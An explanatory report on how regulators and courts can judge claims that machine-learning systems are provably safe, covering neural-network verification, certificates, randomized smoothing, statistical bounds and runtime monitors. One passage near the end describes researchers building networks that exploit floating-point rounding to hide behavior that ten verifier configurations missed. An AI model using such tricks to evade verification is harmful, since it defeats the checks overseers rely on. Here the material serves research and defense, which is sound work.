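# How regulators and courts should weigh claims of provable safety for machine learning

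## What does a claim of provable safety say?

A claim of provable safety is a claim that mathematical proof, and not testing or experience alone, shows a machine-learning system to be safe. In machine learning, developers fit software to data instead of writing out its rules by hand. Developers and researchers make such claims about systems that keep aircraft apart, steer cars or set doses of medicine, using the words "proved", "verified", "certified" or "guaranteed". Used carefully, each of these words refers to a theorem that a mathematical model of the system has one precisely stated property under certain assumptions. Regulators and courts have to decide how much weight to give the theorem as evidence about a real product.

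### The network as a fixed function

Most of these claims concern neural networks. A neural network is a function that turns input numbers into output numbers. A set of other numbers, called weights, determines which output each input produces. The network calculates in layers, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sums through a simple non-linear function. A common choice, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others unchanged.

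*Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) gives an example of a neural network small enough to check by hand. The first layer takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₂) and ReLU(−x₂). The second layer adds the first two results and subtracts the third, so the output is always the larger of the two inputs. Bollig then keeps the same structure but uses weights such as 0.33 and 1.13. The inputs 3 and 2 now give 3.049, 4 and 9 give 9.026, and 4 and 93 give 92.79. The network still seems to approximate the maximum, but a reader cannot tell from the weights how close it is for other inputs.

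Real networks pose the same difficulty on a much larger scale. Training automatically searches for weights that reduce the errors on a set of examples, adjusting millions or billions of weights according to the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025). But the weights stop changing when training ends, and the network is then a fixed function that mathematicians can prove theorems about. If the manufacturer retrains the network, the result is a different function and needs a new proof.

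### The form of the theorem

A test checks one input at a time. Formal verification, the use of proof to check a system, covers a whole set of inputs at once. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) gives the usual form:

for all x in X, ψ(f(x)).

Here f is the network, X is a set of permitted inputs and ψ is a property of the output. A proof claim with its assumptions written out has the form "if these assumptions hold, this model has this property for all these inputs." Such a claim is called a formal guarantee once someone has proved it or computed it by a sound method. The precise statement of the property is called the specification.

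Writing a specification can be harder than proving that a system meets it. As Bollig points out, nobody can define mathematically when a picture shows a dog, and anyone who could would probably not need a neural network. Researchers therefore prove narrower properties. The best known is certified robustness, which guarantees that the output stays the same when a given input changes by no more than a stated amount. For an image classifier, *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) expresses this as a condition that every input x within a distance ε of a given input c must be assigned the same class as c. A network can meet this condition even if that class is wrong.

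Dosing a drug is easier to specify, because a ceiling on the amount in the blood is already a number. Vancomycin, a common hospital antibiotic, can damage the kidneys at high concentrations and fail to cure at low ones. Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026), in *Vancomycert*, trained a small network, with two inner layers of 128 and 64 units, to choose a dose every 12 hours from five inputs: the drug concentration, body temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. Their specification amounts to the inequality

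c + κ · f(c) ≤ C_safe, for every c from 0 to C_safe,

where c is the present concentration, f(c) the dose that the network chooses, κ the highest rise in concentration that one unit of drug causes in the patient, and C_safe the ceiling. In words, a dose may never use up more than the room left under the ceiling.

The inequality covers a single dose. To extend it to a whole course of treatment, Sirman and colleagues used a proof assistant, a program that checks each step of a mathematical argument. Doses are spaced so that each peaks before the next, which means the amount left from earlier doses is falling when the network chooses again. If the level is safe at that moment and the new dose fits within the remaining margin, the level stays safe until the following dose, and the same reasoning applies to every later dose.

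The equally definite assumptions are that the patient is between 18 and 89 years old, weighs between 50 and 100 kg and starts below the ceiling, and that the body behaves like a single well-mixed container that absorbs and clears the drug at known rates. The specification is also limited, because a network that ordered almost no drug would satisfy it. Sirman and colleagues trained their network on simulated patients and did not evaluate how well it treats infections, since they only wanted to show that a network could meet the specification.

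### Verifiers and soundness

For a network with thousands of weights, people check such an inequality with a verifier rather than by hand. A verifier is a program that decides whether a network meets a specification on every input in a given set. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the field's annual competition, in which each tool receives a network, a condition on the inputs, a condition on the outputs and a time limit. The tool can report that the property holds, produce a counterexample (an input for which the property fails), or give no answer.

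The scoring reflects what users need from such a tool. A correct answer earns 10 points, no answer earns nothing and a wrong answer loses 150. The worst error is to report a false specification as proved, and a verifier that never does so is called sound. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but there is no such quick check for a verdict of "proved", so the user has to rely on the tool. Soundness in theory may not be enough. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) describes networks built to exploit the way real computers round numbers and order their calculations. These networks misled every verifier tested.

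### Proof, statistical guarantee and test

Suppose a manufacturer puts a network of this kind into an infusion pump, the hospital device that delivers fluids into a patient at a controlled rate. A nurse programs a dose, and the network sets a limit on how much the pump may deliver. The manufacturer could support the statement "the limit is safe" in three ways.

Engineers might run the network on 3,000 recorded patient states and find a safe limit each time. By itself, this test result covers only those 3,000 states.

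We can conclude more if the 3,000 states are independent random draws from the population that the pump will treat. If the network failed in a share p of cases, the chance of 3,000 successes in a row would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which drops below 5% once p exceeds about one in a thousand. After 3,000 successes, the manufacturer can therefore state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about one in a thousand. This is a statistical guarantee, meaning a bound on a failure rate that holds with a stated confidence, given assumptions about how the data were sampled. A hospital group that makes 10,000 dosing decisions a day could still see ten unsafe limits daily without contradicting the guarantee. The bound also no longer applies if the pump moves to a ward with a different kind of patient, and the National Academies note that statistical guarantees for machine learning rest on assumptions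 that do not hold in practice.

A proof would exclude every failure within the permitted set, including failures on combinations of age, weight and temperature that no engineer thought to test. It carries no confidence level. But if the set stops at 100 kg, the proof doesn't cover a patient who weighs 104 kg. It also doesn't cover any property outside the specification.

The three can't simply be ranked from weak to strong, because a bench test with a real pump exercises the motor and the tubing, which the theorem leaves out. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, describes worst-case guarantees as strong but hard to obtain, because the methods scale badly and need assumptions about the environment. Probabilistic guarantees suit complex systems better but can miss rare events. Proof is most useful for rare events. The National Academies cite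 standards under which critical subsystems can have failure rates below one in a billion. By the arithmetic above, supporting such a figure by sampling would take a manufacturer about three billion trials without a failure.

### Four claims in the word "safe"

Even if a proof about the pump's network is flawless, the manufacturer could mean at least four different claims by "safe". Each claim after the first needs evidence beyond what supports the one before it.

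The narrowest claim is that the network meets its specification. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt et al., 2026) treats a similar dosing problem and keeps this claim separate from the claim that the overall system is safe. It first sets out what the safety of the overall system requires, then how verifying the network contributes to it.

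A second claim is that the software is correct. Other code converts units, passes readings to the network and turns its output into a command for the motor. An error in any of these steps can make the command wrong even when the network's calculation is right. Developers can prove some of this code correct too. In *GlucOS*, Venugopalan, Vijavanand and colleagues (2024) proved the critical components of an automated insulin system correct and had its users help guard against failures. Their evidence for the system as a whole came from simulation and from use by seven people.

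The third claim concerns the whole product, which can fail in ways that a theorem about the network does not cover. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates infusion pumps as medical devices. Its guidance for manufacturers, *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014), lists causes of failure that include a flat battery, a stuck key, a pumping mechanism out of calibration, and a pump placed so high above the patient that the drug runs in by gravity.

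The last claim, that people come to no harm, is the one the public cares about. A nurse may hang a bag with twice the concentration entered into the pump, so the patient gets twice the intended dose even though the pump limits the volume correctly. Staff may also learn to bypass limits that interrupt them too often. The FDA therefore counts the patient, the user and the surroundings as parts of the infusion pump system, and advises manufacturers to evaluate the pump as part of that system.

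### The vocabulary of safety engineering

Safety engineers have terms that describe how the first claim differs from the last. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines how often harm occurs with how severe it is. The National Academies call a system safe when its risk is below the level that society tolerates in the given context. Safety in this sense is a matter of degree, whereas a theorem either holds or does not.

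The operating domain is the range of conditions in which a system is intended and approved to work. The car industry calls it the operational design domain. For the pump, it might be adult wards with trained staff. The set X in the theorem is only a range of numbers, so someone has to show that it covers those conditions. Many industries also use a safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4, to grade how dependable a safety function must be. The National Academies suggest traffic lights as an example of SIL 1 and an aircraft's electronic flight controls as an example of SIL 4.

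A safety case brings these claims together in a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) show where a proof fits into that argument in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*. The verifier's result supports the statement that the formal property holds. The developer must separately justify, by argument rather than proof, that this property captures the intent of the safety requirement and that the formal model represents the network and its surroundings well enough.

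An authority gives a proof regulatory credit when it accepts the proof in place of some or all of the evidence it would otherwise require. For example, the pump's manufacturer might ask to run fewer overdose tests because a proof already covers the ceiling.

### Who judges, and what is at stake

The tools come largely from research. Universities and public institutes built all seven verifiers ranked in the 2025 competition. But manufacturers and software suppliers make the claims that matter in law, in contracts, advertising and applications for approval.

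Several kinds of institution have to judge claims of provable safety, though few of the people involved can check a proof themselves. Product regulators decide whether a device may go on sale, or act after it is on sale. In some sectors the manufacturer assesses its own compliance, and in others an independent body does. The National Academies describe these arrangements as being as diverse as the standards they support. Consumer-protection agencies ask whether an advertisement misled its readers. After an injury, a judge may have to decide whether an expert can present the proof in evidence, and a jury may have to decide what the proof shows about the product.

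An authority that gives a proof too much credit may approve unsafe products. If it reads "proved never to exceed the ceiling" as "safe", it may waive the tests that would have exposed a faulty motor or a confusing display. It may also favor the wrong design, because the dosing network that is easiest to prove safe against overdose is one that underdoses. *Science of Safe AI* reports a related concern from workshop participants, that systems built around exaggerated worst cases could become overcautious and therefore less safe.

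Giving proofs too little credit also carries risks, because current practice is not harmless. Sirman and colleagues cite a finding that 31.7% of patients on vancomycin suffered kidney damage from it, and a dosing system with a sound proof might do better. They also concede that such properties take time to derive and prove, which limits the appeal to industry where no safety-critical property has to be verified. *Science of Safe AI* adds that companies give safety a lower priority because its value is hard to turn into money. A manufacturer has little commercial reason to pay for a proof that doesn't reduce testing or review time.

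## How are guarantees about neural networks computed?

A verifier must use a finite calculation to determine whether a property holds for infinitely many inputs. If it succeeds, the result is a theorem about the network itself. When this takes too much computation, researchers settle for weaker guarantees. They may prove a property of a randomized version of the network, use samples to bound the network's failure rate, or check the system while it runs. Developers can call any of these results a guarantee, so it matters which one they mean.

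### Interval bounds and case splitting

The basic technique can be followed by hand on a network with two inputs:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with x₁ and x₂ both between 0 and 1.

Suppose the specification is that the output is never negative. The check that needs the least computation passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2, and ReLU leaves that range unchanged. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, which ReLU turns into a range from 0 to 1. Subtracting the largest second term from the smallest first term gives f ≥ 0 − 1 = −1.

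This interval bound is correct but too low to prove the specification, because the calculation ignores that both terms depend on the same inputs. The first term is 0 only when both inputs are 0, and the second term is 1 only when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, so the two cannot happen together.

Verifiers can keep part of this connection by enclosing the bent graph of ReLU between straight lines. For s between −1 and 1, ReLU(s) is never more than (s + 1)/2. Using this limit for the second term gives

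f ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 = x₁/2 + 3x₂/2 − 1/2,

which is at least −1/2. The bound has improved, but it still allows negative outputs.

We can prove that f ≥ 0 on the whole square by splitting the problem into two cases. If x₁ ≥ x₂, the second ReLU passes its input through unchanged, and f = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂. If x₁ < x₂, the second ReLU gives zero, and f = x₁ + x₂. Every input belongs to one of these cases, and neither expression can be negative when x₁ and x₂ are nonnegative.

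The first ReLU needed no split because the interval bounds already showed that its input is never negative. Practical verifiers compute bounds first, split on a ReLU that the bounds leave undecided, and then compute tighter bounds in each half. A tool that keeps splitting until it has settled every case will eventually prove or refute the property, but a tool that only computes bounds may return "unknown".

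When this method succeeds, it proves that the network has the specified property for every input in the region. The proof usually assumes exact arithmetic, but the computer that runs the network rounds its numbers.

### From aircraft networks to the 2026 competition

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) applied case splitting to neural networks designed for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. The system's developers had stored the advice in a table of more than 2 GB, which raised concerns about the memory of certified aircraft hardware. A set of 45 neural networks could replace the table and take up less than 3 MB. Each network takes five numbers, including the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both, and scores five possible advisories: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Engineers had tested earlier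 versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters.

Each network contains 300 ReLUs. Splitting on all of them would produce 2³⁰⁰ cases, a number with 91 digits. Katz and colleagues avoided most of this work by extending the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving systems of linear inequalities. Their program temporarily lets a ReLU's output differ from the value its input requires, then repairs the mismatch. It splits on a ReLU only after five repairs. Once it had split on about 10% of the ReLUs, the tightened bounds often determined which case applied to each of the others.

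The program proved that 42 networks never advise "clear of conflict" in a defined set of situations with the other aircraft directly ahead, which took about eight hours in total. Proving a property about distant, slower aircraft took about 110 hours for 41 networks, and the program ran out of time on the remaining four. Another property, that "clear of conflict" would never be the worst-scored advisory when the other aircraft was far away and slower, turned out to be false for 35 networks. The specification needed correcting rather than the networks. Katz and colleagues report that this behavior was later judged acceptable because the networks have a strong bias toward repeating their previous advisory.

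Such problems are now routine. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems with a limit of 116 seconds for each. The main track contained 3,373 problems on 467 networks. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, or 94%. It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182. Like the other leading tools, it combines linear bounds with splitting and runs on graphics processors. Its results varied widely from one set of problems to another:

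| Networks | Parameters | Problems | Proved | Refuted | Undecided or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

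The difficulty of verifying a network depends on more than its size. The winning tool had no trouble with the largest network in the competition, partly because some of that network's problems allow changes to only one pixel. Transformers less than a thousandth of that size, which use more complicated operations than ReLU, were harder. No tool proved any of the traffic-sign properties. The competition results do not show how often verification works on ordinary networks, because the people who proposed the problems had removed many easy ones.

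Developers can train a network to make proofs about it easier, but this makes the network less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe image classifiers trained in this way for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. One network, trained to withstand changes of up to 2/255 in every color value, classifies 83.5% of test images correctly. For 66.0% of test images, the verifier could also prove that no such change alters the answer. When the same design is trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, the figures fall to 57.2% and 35.5%. A developer who advertises the stronger guarantee is therefore offering a network that makes many more mistakes on unaltered images.

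### How hard is verification in principle?

Katz and colleagues point out that verifying ReLU networks, or more exactly deciding whether some permitted input violates the specification, is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems for which a proposed solution is quick to check, and an NP-complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in the class. A method that verified all ReLU networks quickly could therefore be used to solve every problem in NP quickly, and nobody has found one.

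The usual proof that neural networks are hard to verify starts from 3-SAT, a problem in logic. A 3-SAT formula is a list of conditions, each involving up to three true-or-false variables, and the problem is to decide whether any choice of values meets all the conditions. Researchers build a network that imitates the formula, so that finding an input that violates the property being checked amounts to finding such a choice. In *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026) proved that a network with four neurons in each layer and a single input between 0 and 1 is enough, because the digits of that one number can store the values of all the variables. With only one neuron per layer, verification takes polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Whether verification is hard with two or three neurons per layer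 is not known. A manufacturer therefore cannot count on making a deep network easy to verify just by making it narrow.

Until October 2026, many computer scientists would have added that the hardest cases must take exponential time. They relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. The hypothesis is false. OpenAI announced a refutation, which Fortnow and Gasarch covered in "The Exponential Time Refutation" (2026) on their blog *Computational Complexity*. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another, with a version of the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. Aaronson noted on his blog in October 2026 that the running time of OpenAI's algorithm scales roughly like exp(n/√log n) for n variables. That is less than exponential but still enormous.

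The refutation does not make any verifier faster. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026) that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) explains that the improvement extends to other hard problems whose translation into 3-SAT is compact enough. The advantage disappears if translating a problem of size n requires about n log n variables. A regulator judging whether a manufacturer could reasonably have attempted a proof would learn more from how current tools have performed on similar networks than from any of these theorems.

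### Certificates that a simpler program can check

Ladner and colleagues list 1,135 incorrect results in the main track, from eight of the 13 tools. This figure combines wrong verdicts with missing or invalid counterexamples, so it is not a count of false proofs. One tool, Agate, accounts for 955 of the incorrect results, and its developer reports that a last-minute bug made its counterexamples invalid. The winner has one incorrect result, on a set of problems designed to have hard-to-find counterexamples.

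The competition can expose a false "proved" only if another tool finds a counterexample. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported all 200 properties as proved, 77 more than the winner. No tool refuted any of them, but the proposers had already removed most images for which they could find a counterexample, and they warn that the set may not reveal unsound tools. ACT may be better at these problems, but the results can't show whether it is. Another tool, SobolBox, bases its positive verdicts on sampling and optimization. Its developer describes them as "high-confidence but unsound", but the results table counts them alongside the proofs.

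A verifier can remove much of this doubt by producing a certificate, a record of its reasoning that a second, simpler program can check. The small network from the beginning of this section shows how. In the case x₁ < x₂, a counterexample would have to satisfy three inequalities:

x₁ ≥ 0, x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ + x₂ < 0.

Adding the first two inequalities gives x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, which contradicts the third. In the case x₁ ≥ x₂, a counterexample would need x₂ ≥ 0 and 2x₂ < 0, but doubling the first inequality gives 2x₂ ≥ 0, which contradicts the second. The certificate consists of the two cases and their multipliers, which are 1 and 1 for the first case and 2 for the second. A verifier may take days to find the right cases and multipliers for a real network, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition.

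Gokavarapu (2025), in *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification*, sets out the general rule. Write the conditions for a counterexample as a list of linear inequalities, Av ≤ b, where v contains all the numbers in the network. A Farkas certificate, named after the mathematician Gyula Farkas, is a list of multipliers λ, none of them negative, for which

λᵀA = 0 and λᵀb < 0.

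If some v satisfied all the inequalities, multiplying each one by its entry in λ and adding the results would give 0 ≤ λᵀb. But λᵀb is negative, so no such v exists and this case contains no counterexample. The checker uses exact fractions to avoid rounding errors. It then has to confirm that the cases together cover the whole input region, so that the certificates combine into one proof. Gokavarapu proves that the scheme is sound but only outlines the experiments to measure its performance.

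With such a certificate, an authority could check a proof without trusting the manufacturer's verifier or even having a copy of it. It would still have to trust the checker and confirm that the inequalities describe the network in the product. This independence matters more as verifiers come from more varied sources. Researchers had an AI model write the code for Vibecheck, the tool that came second in 2026, over two months. It settled 3,108 problems without a recorded error. The organizers name certificates for every "proved" verdict as a longer-term goal, so the competition does not yet require them.

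### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing sidesteps the network's internal structure. The developer adds random noise to an image many times, runs the network on each noisy copy, and takes the class that wins most often. This majority vote defines a new, "smoothed" classifier. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, separately for each color value. Suppose the winning class has a probability of at least p, with p above one half. Then the smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every image within the distance

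R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding number of standard deviations of the normal distribution.

The formula follows from the worst case, in which a flat boundary separates the winning class from all others and the image moves straight toward it. Moving the image by a distance r moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by r, so the winning class's share drops from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). The class keeps its majority as long as r is smaller than σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

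If σ = 0.5, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is full brightness, and p = 0.9, then Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28 and R is about 0.64. This is a Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A color image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If the change is spread evenly, the guarantee covers a change of up to 0.64/√150,528, or about 0.0017, in each value. That is about 0.4 of one of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. The guarantee also doesn't cover turning a single pixel from black to white, which is a distance of √3, or about 1.73.

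R would have to be about 1.52 to cover a change of one full gray level in every value. With the same noise, the winning class would need a probability p of about 99.9%. More noise also increases R for a given p, but it makes the images harder to recognize, so p tends to fall.

Nobody knows p exactly, so the developer estimates it by sampling. If the winning class appears in 9,100 of 10,000 noisy copies, the developer can state with 99.9% confidence that p is above 0.9, because a class with a probability of 0.9 or less would appear that often in fewer than one in a thousand such samples. Any statement of the guarantee should include this confidence level. The level applies to each image separately, so among 10,000 images certified at 99.9%, up to about ten certificates could be expected to be wrong.

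A success proves, at the stated confidence, that the smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every image within a distance R of one particular image. The proof does not cover the original network, so the product has to use the majority vote, which takes many runs of the network for each decision. Liu, Zhi and colleagues (2024) write in *PROSAC* that the method's main attraction is that it works for any architecture without access to the network's weights, but that it certifies only the images in a given test set. A camera in use will record other images, and each of those would need its own calculation.

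### Bounds on a failure rate

Liu and colleagues extend statistical guarantees, like the one from the infusion pump's 3,000 trials, to systems under adversarial attack. In such an attack, someone alters an input slightly to make the network fail.

One statistical procedure starts with examples drawn independently from the population of interest and not used in training. The tester attacks each example and counts the cases in which the network was right before the attack and wrong after it. The tester then provisionally assumes that the true rate of such failures is above a limit α, and calculates the probability of seeing so few failures under that assumption. If the probability is at most a threshold ζ, the tester rejects the assumption and declares the model safe. Suppose an attack succeeds on 70 of 1,000 images and the limit is 10%. If the true rate were 10% or more, the chance of seeing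 70 or fewer successes would be below one in a thousand, so the model passes at ζ = 0.001.

Attackers can adjust their methods, and a model that withstands an attack at one setting may fail at another. Liu and colleagues therefore test against the worst setting in a fixed list, using an optimization method to avoid trying every setting. The procedure guarantees that a model whose failure rate exceeds α has a probability of at most ζ of passing. This guarantee covers the named attack, at the stated strength, on inputs from the same population as the test inputs, but it does not cover new kinds of attack.

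The definition of failure needs as much attention as the statistics. Failures count only if the network classified the input correctly before the attack, so a network that was always wrong would have a failure rate of zero and would pass. Anyone relying on the result also needs to know the network's error rate when it is not under attack.

A tool's name does not always show whether a manufacturer's guarantee comes from this family of methods or from exhaustive verification. Two tools in the 2026 competition, NNV and n2v, include a statistical mode alongside their exact methods. According to NNV's developers, its statistical mode copes better with large networks but provides only probabilistic guarantees.

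### Barrier functions and runtime monitors

The methods so far deal with one decision at a time. A controller makes a long series of decisions, and each one affects the situation in which it makes the next. To prove such a system safe, engineers often use a barrier function, which assigns a number B(x) to every state x of the system. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, give three conditions:

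1. B(x) ≥ 0 in every state where the system may start.
2. B(x) < 0 in every unsafe state.
3. Wherever B(x) ≥ 0, the rate of change of B is at least −α(B(x)), where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0.

(This α is unrelated to the failure limit above.) The third condition allows B to fall, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero, so B never becomes negative and a system that starts safe stays safe.

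Suppose a pump infuses a drug continuously, and the concentration c in the blood must not exceed 40 units. B could then be the distance to that ceiling, 40 − c. With α(B) = B/2 per hour, the concentration may rise by at most 5 units an hour when it is 30, by 1 unit an hour when it is 38, and not at all when it is 40. If the controller keeps the rise within these limits in every state, the concentration never exceeds the ceiling. Like the vancomycin proof, this one relies on its model of how the body handles the drug.

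For more complicated systems, developers often train a second neural network to serve as the barrier function. A verifier must then check the three conditions over the whole range of states. If it finds a counterexample, the developers add it to the training data and try again. The 2026 competition included 12 problems of this type, from control tasks with two to six state variables, and three tools solved all of them. Larger systems are much harder to verify. Henzinger and colleagues illustrate this with a simple method that checks conditions on a grid of points. With 100 points along each dimension, a system with six state variables requires a trillion points, while following one path through the same space requires about 100.

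They therefore propose using a runtime monitor, a component that checks during operation whether outputs or assumptions stay within permitted limits. Their monitor observes the state at regular intervals and calculates a region that contains every state the system could reach within a short time. A verifier then checks the barrier conditions throughout that region only. If they fail anywhere in it, the monitor raises a warning and can trigger a fail-safe response, such as braking. The monitor does not need access to the controller, which could be a network far too large to verify.

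The proof has to account for timing. Suppose a vehicle needs three seconds to stop and the monitor observes it every tenth of a second. Each check must then cover the next 3.2 seconds (the stopping time plus two intervals) and finish within a tenth of a second. Henzinger and colleagues tested the approach on a simulated satellite rendezvous and report that it detected violations with little computing overhead.

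A positive verdict from the monitor proves that the barrier conditions hold along the system's path for the next few seconds. It does not prove, before the product goes on sale, that the controller is safe. Warnings may be frequent, and some will be false alarms because the calculated region also contains states that the system would never have entered. The guarantee depends on correct readings of the state, a region that contains every state the system could reach, and the fail-safe response. A car can usually brake to a halt, but a pump that stops delivering a vital drug may harm the patient.

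## What can go wrong when the proof is valid?

A formal guarantee holds only if its assumptions are true, so a product can fail when one of them is false, even if the mathematics is correct. These assumptions concern the specification, the computer's arithmetic, the verifier, the unproved code around the network, and the world in which the product operates. Researchers and accident investigators have documented failures in each of these areas.

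### The specification

A specification can leave out a hazard, as the vancomycin ceiling leaves out underdosing. It can also cover far fewer situations than its description suggests. Ladner and colleagues describe a set of competition problems in which a network must keep recognizing an object in a room while the camera moves, as a mobile robot would need to do. But the movements in these problems are tiny, for example 0.01 mm along one axis. A robot that travels at 1 m per second and takes 30 pictures a second moves about 33 mm between pictures, more than 3,000 times as far. Covering that distance would take well over a thousand such proofs, and any of them might fail.

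Certified robustness is also limited to the images that someone has checked. In *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) distinguish three things researchers mean by a certified defense. It can be a training method that reduces the worst-case error, or a score that gives the share of test images on which the network is both correct and provably stable. It can also be a check that runs on every new image, with the network declining to answer if the check fails. Only the last guarantees anything about the particular images that a product receives in use.

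Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Et Tu Certifications* that a certificate cannot show whether someone altered the image before the network received it. Suppose an attacker changes a picture of a stop sign enough for the network to read it as a speed limit. The certificate may then correctly guarantee that the network reads all images close to the altered one as a speed limit, even though the original picture shows a stop sign.

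### The arithmetic of the deployed network

Most proofs assume exact arithmetic, but the deployed network usually works with 32-bit numbers, which hold about seven significant digits, and rounds after every operation. The result can therefore depend on the order of the operations. In 32-bit arithmetic, working from left to right, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0, but 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1. The order depends on the software library, the chip and even how many inputs the computer processes together.

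*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* gives an example. The function x/(1 + |x|), a fast substitute for the S-shaped functions that some networks use, never decreases as x increases. But in 32-bit arithmetic, its value is 0.9375 at x = 15 and 0.93749994 at an x of about 15.000003. A valid proof that the formula never decreases would therefore not hold for the program that computes it.

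Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, tested whether floating-point rounding errors can overturn a verifier's result. They trained one network on handwritten digits and another on the CIFAR-10 photographs, and took 32 images from each collection that a verifier had proved robust. They dimmed each image until the proof only just succeeded, then searched within the distance covered by the proof for an altered image that changed the network's answer. They repeated the search for five standard ways of running the same network on ordinary processors and graphics cards. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found an image that contradicted the proof. On the photographs, the number of failures ranged from six of the 32 images to 25, depending on the implementation.

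Jia and Rinard deliberately chose borderline images, but Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein used unaltered test images in *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022). For each image, they searched for a small change that altered the network's answer, then ran a verifier to check whether any change of that size could do so. A sound verifier would certify none of these images. On an ordinary network with 100 hidden units, a verifier built on a commercial optimization program wrongly certified 1,531 of 9,671 images. On a tiny network with a single hidden unit, β-CROWN, a method included in the current competition winner, wrongly certified 53 of 2,078.

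These results contradict the theorems, but only by a very small margin. The altered images lie at the edge of the certified distance, and an attacker who could make a slightly larger change would not need rounding errors. Jin and colleagues also measured the distances for these networks in ordinary rounded arithmetic, so some of the changes may have slightly exceeded the certified distance. When they used guaranteed bounds on the distance for simpler, linear classifiers, their highest attack success rate dropped from 23.24% to 0.16%.

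A small safety margin subtracted from the certified distance can be too small to cover the rounding error, which depends on the model and the input. Jin and colleagues constructed a case in which the error reached about 1,000. Interval arithmetic, which carries a lower and an upper limit through every calculation, is more reliable. It reduced the success rate of their attack on randomly generated linear classifiers to zero.

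Rounding is a greater concern when the supplier of a network has a reason to deceive. Szász and colleagues built networks that exploit rounding. One classified 98.11% of test digits correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another scored 0.11% when a graphics card processed the images one at a time and 98.11% when it processed them in groups of ten. When Szász and colleagues tested ten verifier configurations on four such networks, every configuration missed the hidden behavior in at least two. The experiments do not show that ordinary training produces networks like these.

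*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* translated older competition problems into C programs. Of 208 problems with a known counterexample, 206 still had one that worked in the translated program. This suggests that the model and the program seldom disagree for ordinary networks, although the test covered only counterexamples, not proofs.

Developers could avoid the question by verifying the program itself. The same researchers tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 small neural-network programs, allowing 15 minutes of processor time per program. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% of the programs, a wrong one on 3% and none on the rest. Most of the wrong verdicts were false alarms, but one tool reported ten faulty programs as safe. These tools can't yet replace verifiers designed for neural networks.

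Researchers can now prove that rounding makes no difference in some networks. In *Spec2Weights*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) had an AI model write the weights of 15 networks for tasks such as checking card numbers and finding the day of the week. They proved 12 of them correct in 32-bit arithmetic. Most of these networks use whole numbers or short binary fractions that are small enough for the computer to add without rounding, so the order of addition cannot change the result. Trained networks rarely have such weights, but a developer can calculate their largest possible rounding error and prove that the output clears the decision threshold by more than that amount.

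Even a valid proof can depend on the computer's settings. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that 16-bit arithmetic, certain fast methods of calculation, and the reduced-precision mode of some graphics chips can invalidate their results. Their proof for a network that measures distances in a maze covers up to 1.39 million steps in 32-bit arithmetic, but in 16-bit arithmetic the network goes wrong at 684 steps. A manufacturer that changes its chip or mathematical library therefore has to show that the old proof still applies, even if the network's weights are the same.

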